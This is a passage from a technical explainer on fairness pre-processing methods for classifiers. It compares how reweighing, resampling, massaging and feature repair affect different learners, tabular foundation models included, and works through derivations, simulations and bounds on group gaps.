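For the ten applicants, $M$ is 0.4 × 25/10 = 1. For the full Adult dataset, with 16,192 women, 32,650 men and a gap of 19.45 points, $M$ is about 2,100. That means about 2,100 women and as many men, or nearly 9 percent of the people in it.

A ranking model's scores determine whose labels change. The rejected women with the highest scores are relabelled as accepted and the accepted men with the lowest scores as rejected, so that the changes affect borderline cases and reduce accuracy only slightly. If the ranking follows the test scores, the woman with 52 becomes a positive example and the man with 55 a negative one. The new applicant's nearest neighbour is now positive, so the 1-neighbour classifier predicts acceptance. Among the five nearest neighbours, one has become positive and another negative, so the 5-neighbour classifier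 still predicts rejection.

| Training data | 1 neighbour | 5 neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Reject | Reject (0.40) |
| Reweighed, weights ignored | Reject | Reject (0.40) |
| Reweighed, weighted vote | Reject | Accept (0.53) |
| Resampled | Accept in 8 of 24 cases | Accept in 9 of 24 cases |
| Massaged | Accept | Reject (0.40) |

Reweighing, resampling and massaging all give the training data the same balanced base rates, yet they lead to different predictions for the same person, and the value of $k$ matters as much as the choice of method. The example shows why reweighing in one classifier and resampling in another are different interventions, although one applicant can't show which combination closes the gap best over a whole test set.

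Any classifier can train on resampled or massaged data, since it has the same form as ordinary training data. However, massaging and preferential sampling also use a second classifier, the ranking model. Changing the ranking model may change which people are relabelled or resampled, so the intervention's effect can vary even when the final classifier stays the same.

### What Kamiran and Calders found

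Kamiran and Calders tested these methods in Weka, a machine-learning program. They prepared the training data in five ways: reweighing, uniform sampling, preferential sampling, and massaging with either naive Bayes or 7-nearest neighbours as the ranking model. They trained naive Bayes, a decision tree and nearest neighbours with $k$ = 1, 3 and 7 on each version. The 25 combinations include reweighing with nearest neighbours, which scikit-learn doesn't support.

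On Adult, preferential sampling reduced the gap between men's and women's rates of positive predictions from 17.93 points to 0.11 for the 7-neighbour classifier, and from 16.48 to 3.32 for the decision tree. The tree's accuracy fell from 86.05 to 84.3 percent. Across all the combinations, massaging and preferential sampling gave the best trade-offs between accuracy and the gap. Reweighing and uniform sampling gave worse trade-offs, although reweighing kept accuracy high.

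Kamiran and Calders concluded that pre-processing works better with *unstable* classifiers, such as decision trees, whose predictions change a lot when the training data change a little. They tested this by massaging the data with a naive Bayes ranking model and then training $k$-nearest-neighbour classifiers, which become more stable as $k$ grows, with $k$ from 1 to 19. Both the remaining gap and the accuracy rose with $k$. This may be because, as in the example of the ten applicants, a 1-neighbour classifier copies each changed label exactly, while a larger neighbourhood averages it with unchanged labels. The effect was modest, with every gap below about 4 points and accuracy between roughly 80 and 82 percent.

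That experiment is good evidence about massaging, because it changes only the stability of one algorithm. The evidence for the general rule is weaker. Under preferential sampling, the fairly stable 7-neighbour classifier ended with a much smaller gap than the unstable tree, although it started with a slightly larger one. Kamiran and Calders also pooled the predictions from ten-fold cross-validation into a single gap for each combination, so it is hard to tell how much of a 3-point difference is due to chance.

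### Models that predict from context

Since then, a new kind of classifier has appeared that cannot use weights for a different reason. A tabular foundation model is a large neural network that its developers train once on many datasets, often synthetic ones. To use it, a bank would supply its labelled customers as "context" together with the new applicants, and the model would predict the applicants' labels in a single pass, without further training. TabPFN was the first of these models. Xia, He and colleagues (2026) report in *Tabular Foundation Models for Weighted Regression and Classification* that the recent TabPFN-3.5 beats carefully tuned conventional methods on TabArena, a broad benchmark.

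The user of a prior-data fitted network does not train it, so there is no training loss to weight. *Correcting Class Imbalance in Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Classification*, which studies rare classes rather than fairness, calls loss-based strategies impossible for these models. Pre-processing must instead select, copy or edit the context examples. This can reduce accuracy, which depends heavily on the number of context examples, according to *Closing the Context Gap* (2026).

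The most detailed tests of pre-processing come from Kenfack, Ebrahimi Kahou and Aïvodji (2025), in *Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models*. They tried three methods on eight datasets:

- Group balancing selects a context with equally many people from each group.
- The correlation remover subtracts from each feature the part that a linear formula can predict from the protected attribute.
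- Uncertainty-based selection trains a second model to guess each person's group and keeps only the people for whom it can't rule out either group at a 95 percent confidence level.

These are some of the results for TabPFN's second version. The gap is the absolute value of SPD in percentage points, averaged over repeated splits. ACSIncome is a newer counterpart to Adult. The task in Public Coverage is to predict who has public health insurance, and the task in CelebA is to predict whether people rated a face as attractive. The protected attribute is gender in all three.

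| Context | ACSIncome: accuracy, gap | Public Coverage: accuracy, gap | CelebA: accuracy, gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 80.8%, 14.2 | 84.7%, 1.8 | 80.6%, 14.5 |
| Group-balanced | 81.0%, 14.1 | 84.5%, 1.8 | 80.5%, 15.1 |
| Correlation remover | 81.4%, 26.8 | 84.6%, 1.6 | 80.5%, 13.2 |
| Uncertainty-based (TabPFN guesses the group) | 80.1%, 8.9 | 81.6%, 2.1 | 79.9%, 10.0 |

Uncertainty-based selection worked best where the gap was large. On Adult, it cut the gap from 17.0 points to 5.5, while accuracy fell from 85.7 to 82.1 percent. On Public Coverage, where there was hardly any gap to close, it lowered accuracy by 3 points without improving fairness. Kenfack and colleagues also applied this method to two other foundation models, TabICL and TabDPT, and found similar fairness in all three, though TabICL was less accurate. The choice among foundation models therefore seems to matter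 little for this intervention.

Group balancing had almost no effect. It equalises the number of men and women but leaves each group's base rate unchanged, whereas Kamiran and Calders' resampling equalises the base rates, so this result isn't evidence against their method. Kenfack and colleagues didn't test that method or massaging, though both would be easy to apply to a context. Resampling might even work better here than with ordinary classifiers, because no one would have to appear twice. The version of TabPFN they used accepts at most 10,000 examples, and a balanced context of that size drawn from Adult would need about 800 of the dataset's nearly 1,800 high-earning women.

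The correlation remover made the gap clearly worse on four of the eight datasets. After the transformation, TabPFN could predict a person's protected attribute from the other features with 100 percent accuracy, compared with 77 percent on the original ACSIncome data. The method shifts each feature by an amount that depends on the person's group, and a flexible model can detect the shift. If ages are whole numbers, for instance, men's and women's ages end up with different decimals. When Kenfack and colleagues transformed only the context and left the test data alone, the accuracy of predicting gender on ACSIncome fell to 54 percent and the predictions became fairer. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem extends beyond foundation models, as the correlation remover also severely worsened fairness in XGBoost, a popular form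 of gradient boosting.

That later study makes the intervention part of the developers' own training. Its model, FairTFM, learns from synthetic tasks in which a randomly chosen feature is treated as the protected attribute, and a user only has to mark the real one in the context. Across 120 tasks from US census surveys, it reduced fairness gaps by 32 to 75 percent compared with the strongest standard foundation model, but its accuracy was 2 to 11 percent lower. The standard models were the most accurate of those compared and also among the least fair. *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens* (Liu, Khalil and Goel, 2026) similarly concludes that TabPFN's ordinary training helps fairness but is insufficient.

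Sample weights may soon be an option as well. In November 2026, Xia and colleagues released WeightedPFN, a version of TabPFN-3.5 that accepts them. A foundation model of this type compares a new case with every context example and, roughly speaking, averages the examples according to their similarity. WeightedPFN multiplies each similarity $k_i$ by the example's sample weight:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{w_i\,k_i}{\sum_j w_j\,k_j}$$

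The weighted vote among neighbours is the special case where $k_i$ is 1 for the nearest $k$ examples and 0 for the rest. The full model repeats this step in many layers, so it also needed about half an hour of extra training to learn to use the weights. TabPFN's own developers have added an experimental interface for sample weights, but as of 17 November 2026, no released model supported it.

Xia and colleagues tested WeightedPFN on missing data and on choosing treatments, but not on fairness. In the test closest to reweighing, they removed examples with a probability that depended on the outcome and some of the features, then used weights to correct for the loss. Reweighing's weights similarly depend on the label and one characteristic of the person. Across 110 regression datasets, WeightedPFN's average error in this test was 0.547 standard deviations of the outcome, lower than the 0.583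 of the unweighted TabPFN-3.5. When examples were missing purely at random, so the weights had nothing to correct, WeightedPFN's error was slightly higher, at 0.458 against 0.448.

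## How weights change what a classifier learns

Even when a classifier accepts sample weights, reweighing has an effect only if the weights change its predictions. If the classifier also takes the protected attribute as an input, a short derivation gives the predictions it should learn from the reweighed data, which are the same for every kind of classifier. If the effects of reweighing differ between such classifiers, the differences must therefore come from how their actual predictions depart from the derived ones.

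### The shift in log-odds

Take all the people who have the same features $x$ and belong to the same group $s$. The odds of a positive label among them are the number of positives divided by the number of negatives. Reweighing counts each positive $w(s,1)$ times and each negative $w(s,0)$ times, so the odds become

$$\text{odds}_w(x,s) = \frac{w(s,1)}{w(s,0)} \times \text{odds}(x,s)$$

Kamiran and Calders' formula for the weights simplifies to $w(s,y) = P(y)/P(y \mid s)$, and the multiplier is therefore

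$$\frac{w(s,1)}{w(s,0)} = \frac{P(Y=1)/P(Y=0)}{P(Y=1 \mid s)/P(Y=0 \mid s)}$$

This is the odds of a positive label in the whole dataset divided by the odds in the person's group. On the scale of log-odds, where $\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, multiplication becomes addition, and everyone in group $s$ shifts by

$$\text{logit}\,P(Y=1) - \text{logit}\,P(Y=1 \mid s)$$

The features $x$ do not appear in this expression, so the shift is the same for everyone in the group.

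Suppose a minority makes up 20 percent of the data and has a base rate of 13.5 percent, while the majority has a base rate of 10 percent. The overall base rate is 0.2 × 13.5 + 0.8 × 10 = 10.7 percent. The minority's shift is logit(0.107) − logit(0.135) = −2.12 + 1.86 = −0.26, and the majority's is +0.08. The minority's shift is larger because the overall rate is closer to the majority's rate.

With a cut-off of 0.5, the shift has the same effect on decisions as leaving the data unchanged and using a different cut-off for each group. The table gives these cut-offs for the loan example, for Adult, and for the minority just described.

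| Data | Group | Base rate | Odds multiplied by | Shift in log-odds | Equivalent cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan example | Unprivileged | 25% | 3.00 | +1.10 | 0.25 |
| Loan example | Privileged | 67% | 0.50 | −0.69 | 0.67 |
| Adult | Women | 11% | 2.55 | +0.94 | 0.28 |
| Adult | Men | 30.5% | 0.72 | −0.33 | 0.58 |
| 20% minority | Minority | 13.5% | 0.77 | −0.26 | 0.57 |
| 20% minority | Majority | 10% | 1.08 | +0.08 | 0.48 |

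On the Adult dataset, an ideal classifier trained with the weights would give a positive prediction to a woman with a 30 percent chance of earning more than $50,000, but not to a man with a 55 percent chance. Reweighing changes decisions only for people whose original score lies between the equivalent cut-off and 0.5. For the minority in the last example, that range is 0.50 to 0.57.

### Why flexible classifiers should agree

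With enough data, a flexible classifier's score approaches the true share of positives among people like the one it is scoring. If it trains on weighted data, its score approaches the weighted share instead, so reweighing shifts the score by the difference between the two shares. Two such classifiers that agree before reweighing should also agree afterwards, so the effect of reweighing would not depend on which one is used.

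Several of the classifiers described earlier can represent the shift exactly. A logistic regression that includes group membership as a feature only has to change its intercept and group coefficient. Its other coefficients stay the same if the model has the right form for the data. A decision tree multiplies the odds by the right number in any leaf that contains only one group, as does a weighted vote among neighbours from one group.

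Real datasets are finite, and real classifiers have limited flexibility. The agreement can fail if the model is too simple for the data, is regularised, memorises the training labels, or is trained without the protected attribute as a feature.

### Models that are too simple

A tree that stops growing early can have leaves that contain both groups. Suppose a leaf holds ten unprivileged and ten privileged loan applicants, and four in each group would repay. Without weights, the tree gives all of them a score of 0.40. With the weights from the loan example, the positives add up to 4 × 2 + 4 × 0.75 = 11 and the negatives to 6 × 0.67 + 6 × 1.5 = 13, so the score rises to 11/24 = 0.46 and the tree still rejects everyone. If the tree then splits the leaf by group, the scores become 0.67 for the unprivileged applicants and 0.25 for the privileged ones, as the derivation requires, and the tree approves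 the ten unprivileged applicants.

In the original data, splitting this leaf by group does not lower the Gini impurity, because both groups have a 40 percent repayment rate. In the weighted data, the same split lowers the impurity from 0.50 to 0.41. Reweighing can thus lead a tree to use group membership where membership was previously uninformative. Whether the tree makes the split depends on its stopping rule.

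Naive Bayes errs differently, because it treats features as independent evidence even when they overlap. Suppose the loan data record the group twice, once directly and once through a feature that always coincides with it. An unprivileged applicant's true odds of repaying are 1/3, a probability of 25 percent. Naive Bayes multiplies by 1/3 twice and arrives at odds of 1/9, or 10 percent. After reweighing, both features drop out of the calculation, as group membership alone did in the earlier example, and the score is 50 percent. Reweighing therefore has a larger effect in naive Bayes than in an ideal classifier, whose score would rise from 25 percent to the same 50 percent. Real proxies overlap less exactly, but double counting would help to explain why, in the follow-up study by Blow and colleagues, naive Bayes started with the largest gaps by race and finished almost level with the random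 forest.

In a linear model, the weights can also alter coefficients unrelated to the group. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, give the example of a straight line fitted to data that follow a curve. The line cannot fit the curve everywhere, and the weights determine where errors matter most, so different weights usually produce a different line.

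### Local and global learners

Researchers studying biased samples had earlier sorted classifiers by how they respond to this kind of change. Weighting resembles selection, since giving a person a weight of 2 is like making such people twice as likely to enter the data. Zadrozny (2004), in *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*, distinguished four cases, in which selection depends on nothing about the person, only on the features, only on the label, or on both.

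Zadrozny focused on selection that depends only on features, which changes how common each kind of person is but not the share of positives among people with given features. A learning algorithm is *local* if, with unlimited data, its output depends only on that share, $P(y \mid x)$, and *global* if its output also depends on $P(x)$, the mix of people in the data. Zadrozny classified logistic regression as local, and naive Bayes and decision trees as global.

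Zadrozny tested this on the Adult dataset by making people under 30 nine times as likely as older people to enter the training set. As the training sets grew, the harm to logistic regression shrank, but naive Bayes got worse. The decision tree did surprisingly well, and Zadrozny suggested that selection had distorted its choice of splits but not the estimates in its leaves.

Reweighing falls outside this simplest case because its weights depend on the label as well as the group. The weights are meant to change $P(y \mid x)$, and a local learner's predictions move by exactly the resulting shift in log-odds. The changed mix of people also affects a global learner. In the loan example, unprivileged applicants whose features suggest that they would repay become more common in the weighted data, which can change where a tree splits or how naive Bayes uses other features.

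However, Fan, Davidson and colleagues argue in *An Improved Categorization of Classifier's Sensitivity on Sample Selection Bias*, a reply that Zadrozny co-wrote, that almost any learner can be "local" or "global", depending on the dataset. They call a learner local if it can represent the true relationship in the data, and global otherwise. When naive Bayes and decision trees could represent the true relationship in artificial data, biased selection did not affect them.

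Their evidence that logistic regression can be global is weaker. On six tasks of sorting newsgroup posts, its error rate differed by at most half a percentage point between biased and unbiased training data, and on four of the six it was lower with the biased data. The decision tree's error rate nearly doubled on one task, from 10.5 to 20.3 percent. For reweighing, their useful point is that the same classifier may follow the ideal shift on one dataset and depart from it on another, so a ranking of classifiers from Adult may not hold on COMPAS.

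### Regularisation and small groups

Regularisation limits how closely a model fits its training data, often by adding a penalty for large coefficients. In a logistic regression, this shrinks the coefficient for the group towards 0 both before and after reweighing. A strong penalty therefore tends to reduce the starting gap, leaving less for the weights to change. The shrinkage is stronger when the group is small, because fewer people contribute to the prediction error that training balances against the penalty.

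Limits on a tree, such as a minimum number of people per leaf, have a similar effect. If a group has few members in the data, such a limit may prevent the tree from ever splitting on group membership.

A flexible model without such limits has the opposite problem. Chen, Johansson and Sontag, in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, separate the gap between two groups' error rates into three parts:

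$$\text{gap} = |(N_0 - N_1) + (B_0 - B_1) + (V_0 - V_1)|$$

$N$ is noise, the error that even the best possible classifier would make with the available features. $B$ is bias in the statistical sense, the systematic error of a model that is too simple for a group. $V$ is variance, the error that comes from the particular training sample, and it tends to be large when a flexible model learns about a small group. Noise doesn't depend on the model, so the starting gaps of two classifiers on the same data can differ only because of bias and variance.

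Unequal weights can increase variance. A standard approximation for the effective size of a weighted sample is $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$. In the loan example, the 40 unprivileged applicants provide about as much information as 30 unweighted ones, and the 60 privileged applicants about as much as 53. This loss is likely to affect a tree with small leaves more than a logistic regression, which estimates only one number per feature.

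### Memorised labels

Weights can't change the score of a leaf in which everyone has the same label, because the positives' share of the total weight is 0 or 1 whatever the weights are. They can't change the vote of a single nearest neighbour for the same reason.

A tree grown until every leaf is pure can respond to weights only by choosing different splits. It treats each training label as certain, so its scores are all 0 or 1, and no one is close enough to the cut-off for the shift in log-odds to change their classification. The derivation still holds, but this tree never estimates the probability that the weights are supposed to change.

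Neural networks can memorise their training data too, and Byrd and Lipton studied how weights affect them when they do. In their main experiment, a network learned to tell cats from dogs in 10,000 small photographs, with weights that favoured one class over the other by up to 256 to 1. Early in training, the weights strongly affected the share of test images that the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the weights had no clear relationship to that share. The experiment compared 17 weightings, taking a majority vote over nine random starting points for each. On average, 82 percent of the 17 resulting models agreed on a test image. Models that differed only in their starting point agreed 78 percent of the time.

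The effect also faded when Byrd and Lipton deliberately mislabeled 5 percent of the training images. The classes then overlapped, so the weights should have mattered, but the network could still fit every training label. The effect of the weights depends on whether the model can separate its training data, not on whether the true classes overlap.

The logistic loss explains why. For an example that the network classifies correctly by a margin $m$, the loss is close to $e^{-m}$ when $m$ is large, and a weight $w$ changes it to

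$$w\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m - \ln w)}$$

Giving an example a weight of $w$ is equivalent to reducing its margin by $\ln w$, which is only 5.5 even for a weight of 256. Once the network has fitted every label, it can keep lowering the loss by increasing all its margins. As the margins grow without limit, this fixed reduction becomes negligible.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved a version of this for linear classifiers. If a straight boundary can separate the classes, weights affect how quickly training approaches its final boundary but not where that boundary lies. If the classes overlap, weights also change the final boundary. In the separable case, training converges very slowly, with an error that shrinks like $1/\ln t$ after $t$ steps, so a network that stops after an ordinary amount of training may still be strongly affected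 by the importance weights. Byrd and Lipton saw this slow convergence in BERT, a language model that users normally train for three or four passes on a new task. With extreme weights, its predictions took more than 100 passes to settle.

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, traced the problem to the exponential in the loss. They replaced it with a loss that falls like $1/m^\alpha$, for which a weight rescales the margin instead of subtracting a constant:

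$$\frac{w}{m^\alpha} = \frac{1}{(m/w^{1/\alpha})^\alpha}$$

A proportional change does not shrink as the margins grow. In image experiments that used weights, test accuracy was up to 9 percent higher with the new loss than with the usual one.

*Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) examines the early phase of training. They trained a network on two common classes of handwritten digits, with 100 examples each, and two rare ones, with 10 each. Without weights, the network distinguished the common classes by step 40 but did not tell the rare ones apart until step 183. With weights, it learned all the distinctions at a similar pace and had made balanced progress by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, the weighted and unweighted versions still end at the same solution.

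These studies weighted whole classes and did not test reweighing, but the argument about margins applies to any fixed positive weights. Copies act like weights, as Wang and colleagues point out, so replacing reweighing with resampling by copying does not help in a memorising network. Removing examples does work, and Byrd and Lipton found that it clearly changed a network's predictions. Massaging should also work, since the network would memorise the changed labels.

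Regularisation weakens the effect of reweighing in a simple model, but in a network that would otherwise memorise its data, a penalty on large coefficients restores some of the effect by keeping the margins from growing indefinitely. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not restore the effect in Byrd and Lipton's experiments. They objected that using a penalty this way makes the strength of the weighting depend on a setting that developers usually choose for other reasons.

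The problem may extend to other fairness methods. *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* reports that existing methods made image classifiers fairer by making them worse for every group, and argues that most methods designed for simple models should not be used with highly flexible ones. A small network is less likely to fit every training example in a dataset such as Adult, because many people there have similar features but different labels. Doing so would take a large network and long training.

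### Leaving out the protected attribute

So far the classifier has known each person's group. Developers often remove this information, and Yang, Chang and Chen (2026), in *Fairness May Backfire*, note that laws on credit and employment in many places forbid its use in predictions. Reweighing is still possible, because only the calculation of the weights requires the protected attribute. But the classifier can no longer apply a separate shift to each group. The odds for people with features $x$ are instead multiplied by

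$$\frac{\sum_s w(s,1)\,P(s \mid x, Y=1)}{\sum_s w(s,0)\,P(s \mid x, Y=0)}$$

which depends on how much the features reveal about the group. If they reveal nothing beyond what the label already does, the numerator and denominator are both 1 and an ideal classifier does not change at all. If they reveal the group completely, the full shift returns.

Between these extremes, people receive a shift closer to that of the group they resemble. Suppose 80 percent of the loan applicants with certain features are unprivileged, both among those who would repay and among those who would not. The multiplier is then (0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0.75) / (0.8 × 0.67 + 0.2 × 1.5) = 2.1, and it applies to the odds of every applicant with these features. With group membership as an input, the classifier would instead have tripled the odds of the unprivileged applicants and halved those of the privileged ones. If 80 percent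 of the applicants with certain features are privileged, the multiplier is 0.75, so the unprivileged applicants who share those features lose from an intervention meant to help their group.

Yang and colleagues prove a related result about the most accurate classifier that satisfies a fairness constraint. When the classifier can use the protected attribute, the constraint never harms the disadvantaged group and never benefits the advantaged one. Without the attribute, the constraint can help or harm either group, and can even move both in the same direction, depending on the data. The theorem does not cover reweighing, but the multiplier above shows how similar reversals can arise for individuals.

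Removing the attribute also gives classifiers another way to differ. A flexible model may detect a person's group from a combination of occupation, hours and marital status that a logistic regression can only partly use. The two models would then shift that person's prediction differently, even with identical weights.

### Six classifiers on simulated data

Ionescu and colleagues made the most careful comparison of reweighing across classifiers. They used simulated data, so they knew each person's true probability of having a health problem (the positive label) and could repeat the experiment 3,000 times. Each repetition used 7,000 people for training and 3,000 for testing. A logistic formula generated the labels from group membership and three other variables unrelated to the group.

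Group B always had a base rate of 10 percent. Group A made up either 20 or 50 percent of the people and had a base rate of 7, 10 or 13.5 percent, which gives six conditions. In each condition, Ionescu and colleagues trained six classifiers with and without weights on the same data, always with group membership as a feature and a cut-off of 0.5. The main outcome was the false negative rate (FNR), which is the share of people with the problem whom the classifier misses, or 1 minus the true positive rate.

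When the groups had the same base rate, logistic regression hardly changed, as it should when all the weights are close to 1. When the base rates differed, reweighing raised the FNR of the group with the higher one. In logistic regression, the size of the increase broadly followed the shift in log-odds:

| Group with the higher base rate | Shift in log-odds | Change in its FNR (points) | Extra missed cases per 10,000 members |
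|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of people, base rate 13.5% | −0.26 | +6.1 | 82 |
| 50% of people, base rate 10% | −0.18 | +5.3 | 53 |
| 50% of people, base rate 13.5% | −0.16 | +3.6 | 48 |
| 80% of people, base rate 10% | −0.07 | +2.0 | 20 |

The shift also explains why reweighing only about halved the gap in positive predictions, for instance from 4.1 to 2.1 points for the minority with the higher base rate. In the simulation, belonging to that group adds 0.70 to a person's log-odds when the other variables are equal, but the weights remove only 0.34, the log-odds difference between the base rates of 13.5 and 10 percent. The sizes of the groups affect only how this total is divided between them, and a small group receives most of the adjustment.

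The direction of the effect hardly depended on the classifier. Four conditions with unequal base rates, two groups and six classifiers give 48 comparisons, and in 47 of them the FNR moved the expected way. The exception was a decision tree in which the majority's FNR stayed practically the same. The size of the effect did depend on the classifier, as these changes in FNR show, in percentage points:

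| Classifier | Minority with the higher base rate | Majority with the higher base rate | Minority with the lower base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | +6.08 | +2.02 | −11.17 |
| Logistic regression, regularised | +6.24 | +2.08 | −11.47 |
| Neural network | +5.81 | +1.90 | −10.90 |
| Random forest | +4.96 | +1.43 | −7.45 |
| Decision tree | +4.52 | +2.26 | −4.28 |
| Gradient boosting | +3.92 | +1.41 | −5.44 |

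The two logistic regressions and the neural network gave similar results, as the derivation predicts for models that can represent the shift. The network had only 32 and 16 units in its two middle layers and was probably too small to memorise 7,000 partly random labels, so the weights on the training examples kept their effect. The penalty in the regularised regression made almost no difference.

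Reweighing had less effect on the three tree-based methods. For the minority with the lower base rate, it reduced missed cases by 11.5 points in the regularised logistic regression but by only 4.3 in the decision tree. Ionescu and colleagues attribute this partly to smaller starting gaps in the tree-based models. That minority had only about 100 positive cases in each training set, so the trees had little opportunity to learn how it differed from the majority.

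With 3,000 repetitions, these differences are far larger than chance would produce, so they are solid evidence that the effect depends on the classifier. A study with a single split could easily miss this or rank the classifiers in the wrong order. For the minority with the higher base rate, the average effects in the logistic regression and the decision tree are only 1.6 points apart, but judging by the width of the confidence intervals, the effect typically varied between repetitions by about 3 points in the logistic regression and by more than 5 in the decision tree.

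The design favours logistic regression because a logistic formula generated the data. It also makes agreement between classifiers more likely, because group membership was always a feature and the other variables contained no proxies for it. Without that feature, the weights would hardly have changed what an ideal classifier learned. Ionescu and colleagues mostly kept the software's default settings and did not tune the classifiers, so part of the contrast between gradient boosting and logistic regression may come from those settings. They did not test naive Bayes or nearest neighbours.

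### The decision tree that overshot

In one condition, where the minority had the higher base rate, reweighing made the decision tree less fair. Before reweighing, the tree's false negative rate was 0.3 points lower for the minority than for the majority. Reweighing raised the minority's rate by 4.5 points and left the majority's nearly unchanged, so the minority's rate ended up 4.3 points higher than the majority's.

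The weights depend on the base rates in the labels, not on the classifier's behaviour, so the intended shift for this minority is −0.26 regardless of the classifier's FNR gap. Logistic regression started with a gap of 10.3 points in the minority's favour, so a push in the other direction reduced it to 2.1, but the same push took the tree past parity.

The tree's starting gap was probably small because the tree made limited use of group membership. A classifier that ignored the group would miss more of the minority's cases, because more of them occur in people whose other features suggest a low risk. A rough calculation from the simulation's formula gives a difference of 7 or 8 points. The unweighted tree fell between this and the logistic regression, which used the group fully. It had only about 190 positive minority cases to learn from, and every leaf needed at least 20 people. Reweighing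 removes about half of the group's effect from the training data, so the tree gained even less from splitting on group membership and moved closer to ignoring it. By this account, the groups were balanced before reweighing only because two opposing errors happened to offset each other, and the weights disturbed that balance.

One response is to fit the weights to the classifier. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (Saini, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) does this with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and randomly alters the best candidates found so far. For a single protected attribute with two values, each candidate is a set of four weights between 0 and 2, one for each combination of group and label. The algorithm trains the chosen classifier with each set, measures its predictive performance and fairness by cross-validation, and keeps the sets with the best trade-offs.

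Across eleven datasets, weights found by search could produce better trade-offs than Kamiran and Calders' formula or equal weights, though how much they helped depended on the metrics that guided the search. The search found improvements on the most datasets when its goals were accuracy and equal rates of positive predictions. Unlike the formula, the search can detect when a classifier has little or no gap to close. But it requires training the classifier many times, and a developer who switched classifiers would have to repeat it.

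## Editing the features so that any classifier is fairer

Reweighing doesn't change the features, so its effect depends on how each classifier responds to the weights. Other pre-processing methods edit the features. If the edited features contain no information about group membership, a classifier that sees only those features can't favour either group, whatever algorithm it uses. The term "model-agnostic" therefore fits these methods better than it fits reweighing, and a short theorem shows how far it applies.

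### Repairing one feature at a time

Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014) proposed what is now called the disparate impact remover in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*. It gives people who rank equally high within their own groups the same value. For a test score, the procedure has four steps:

1. Find the person's rank within their own group.
2. Look up the score at that rank in every group.
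3. Take the median of those scores, which for two groups is the midpoint.
4. Replace the person's score with that median.

If $F_s(x)$ is the share of group $s$ with values up to $x$, and $F_A^{-1}(r)$ is the median value at rank $r$, the repaired value is

$$\bar{x} = F_A^{-1}(F_s(x))$$

In Feldman and colleagues' invented example, women's scores on a college admission test average 550 with a standard deviation of 100, while men's average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. The repair gives each group an average of 475 and a standard deviation of 75. A woman with 750 and a man with 500 are both two standard deviations above their group's average, so both get 625. The repair doesn't change the order within each group or the labels.

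A partial repair moves each value only a fraction $\lambda$ of the way, to $(1-\lambda)x + \lambda\bar{x}$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the man's score becomes 562.5 and the woman's 687.5. This preserves more of the original information than a full repair does, but also more of the gap.

The method has two practical limits. New applicants' features need the same repair, so someone must know each applicant's group when the decision is made, even though the classifier doesn't use it. The features also need an order, so Feldman and colleagues dropped unordered ones, such as occupation in the Adult dataset. Yes-or-no features have an order but too few values, because everyone in a group with the same value has the same rank. If 20 percent of women and 40 percent of men have a 1, a fixed rule can make the shares equal only by merging the two values.

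### Learned fair representations

Zemel and colleagues' method from 2013, learned fair representations, replaces all the features at once. It describes each person by their resemblance to a small set of prototypes, which are points in the space of features. With $d$ as the distance and $v_k$ as prototype $k$, the person's degree of membership in that prototype is

$$m_k(x) = \frac{e^{-d(x,v_k)}}{\sum_j e^{-d(x,v_j)}}$$

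Training moves the prototypes to serve three goals at once. The average membership in each prototype should be the same in both groups, the memberships should allow a rough reconstruction of the original features, and the memberships should predict the label.

The fairness goal requires only that the two groups have equal average memberships, so a classifier can still treat them differently. Suppose there are two prototypes. Every unprivileged person has a membership of 0.5 in each, while half of the privileged people have 0.9 in the first and the other half have 0.1. The averages are equal, but a classifier that approves everyone above 0.8 on the first prototype approves half of the privileged group and none of the unprivileged one. Drawing one prototype at random for each person, using the memberships as probabilities, would prevent this because each prototype would then be equally common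 in both groups.

### A limit on the gap for every classifier

Let $Z$ stand for the edited features, and let $P_u$ and $P_p$ be their joint distributions in the unprivileged and privileged groups. The total variation distance between the two is the largest difference in probability that they give to any set of values:

$$TV = \max_B |P_u(B) - P_p(B)|$$

A classifier that uses only $Z$ approves everyone whose values fall in some set $B$. Its approval rates are $P_u(B)$ and $P_p(B)$, so its SPD is the difference between them, and that difference can't exceed the maximum over all sets. Therefore

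$$|SPD| \le TV$$

for every such classifier. Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018) prove a version of this in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*. If the distance is 0.05, no decision tree, neural network or deliberately discriminatory rule can produce a gap of more than 5 points.

The bound applies to the final gap, not to the intervention effect. With a distance of 0, every classifier ends at an SPD of 0, so the effect is as large as the starting gap. For the two invented classifiers that started at −0.30 and −0.10, the effects would be +0.30 and +0.10. A study that reported only effects would show that they depend strongly on the classifier, even though the final gap would be the same for both.

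The distance also measures how well someone could guess the protected attribute. Any classifier's decisions can serve as such guesses: label everyone approved as privileged and everyone refused as unprivileged. In the loan example, this is wrong for the 20 percent of unprivileged applicants who were approved and the 40 percent of privileged ones who were refused. The average of the two, the balanced error rate (BER), is 0.30, and $1 - 2 \times 0.30$ gives back the gap of 0.40. In *Provably Fair Representations*, McNamara, Ong and Williamson (2017) use this relationship to prove that

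$$|SPD| \le 1 - 2\,BER^*$$

where $BER^*$ is the lowest error that any predictor of the group can achieve. If the best predictor has a BER of 0.45, no classifier can have a gap above 10 points.

Feldman and colleagues had earlier linked the BER to the disparate impact ratio, DI. They used the "80 percent rule" of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which treats a DI below 0.8 as a warning sign. Suppose a classifier approves a share $\beta$ of the unprivileged group and its DI is exactly 0.8. It then approves $1.25\beta$ of the privileged group, which makes the gap $0.25\beta$ and the BER

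$$\tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{\beta}{8}$$

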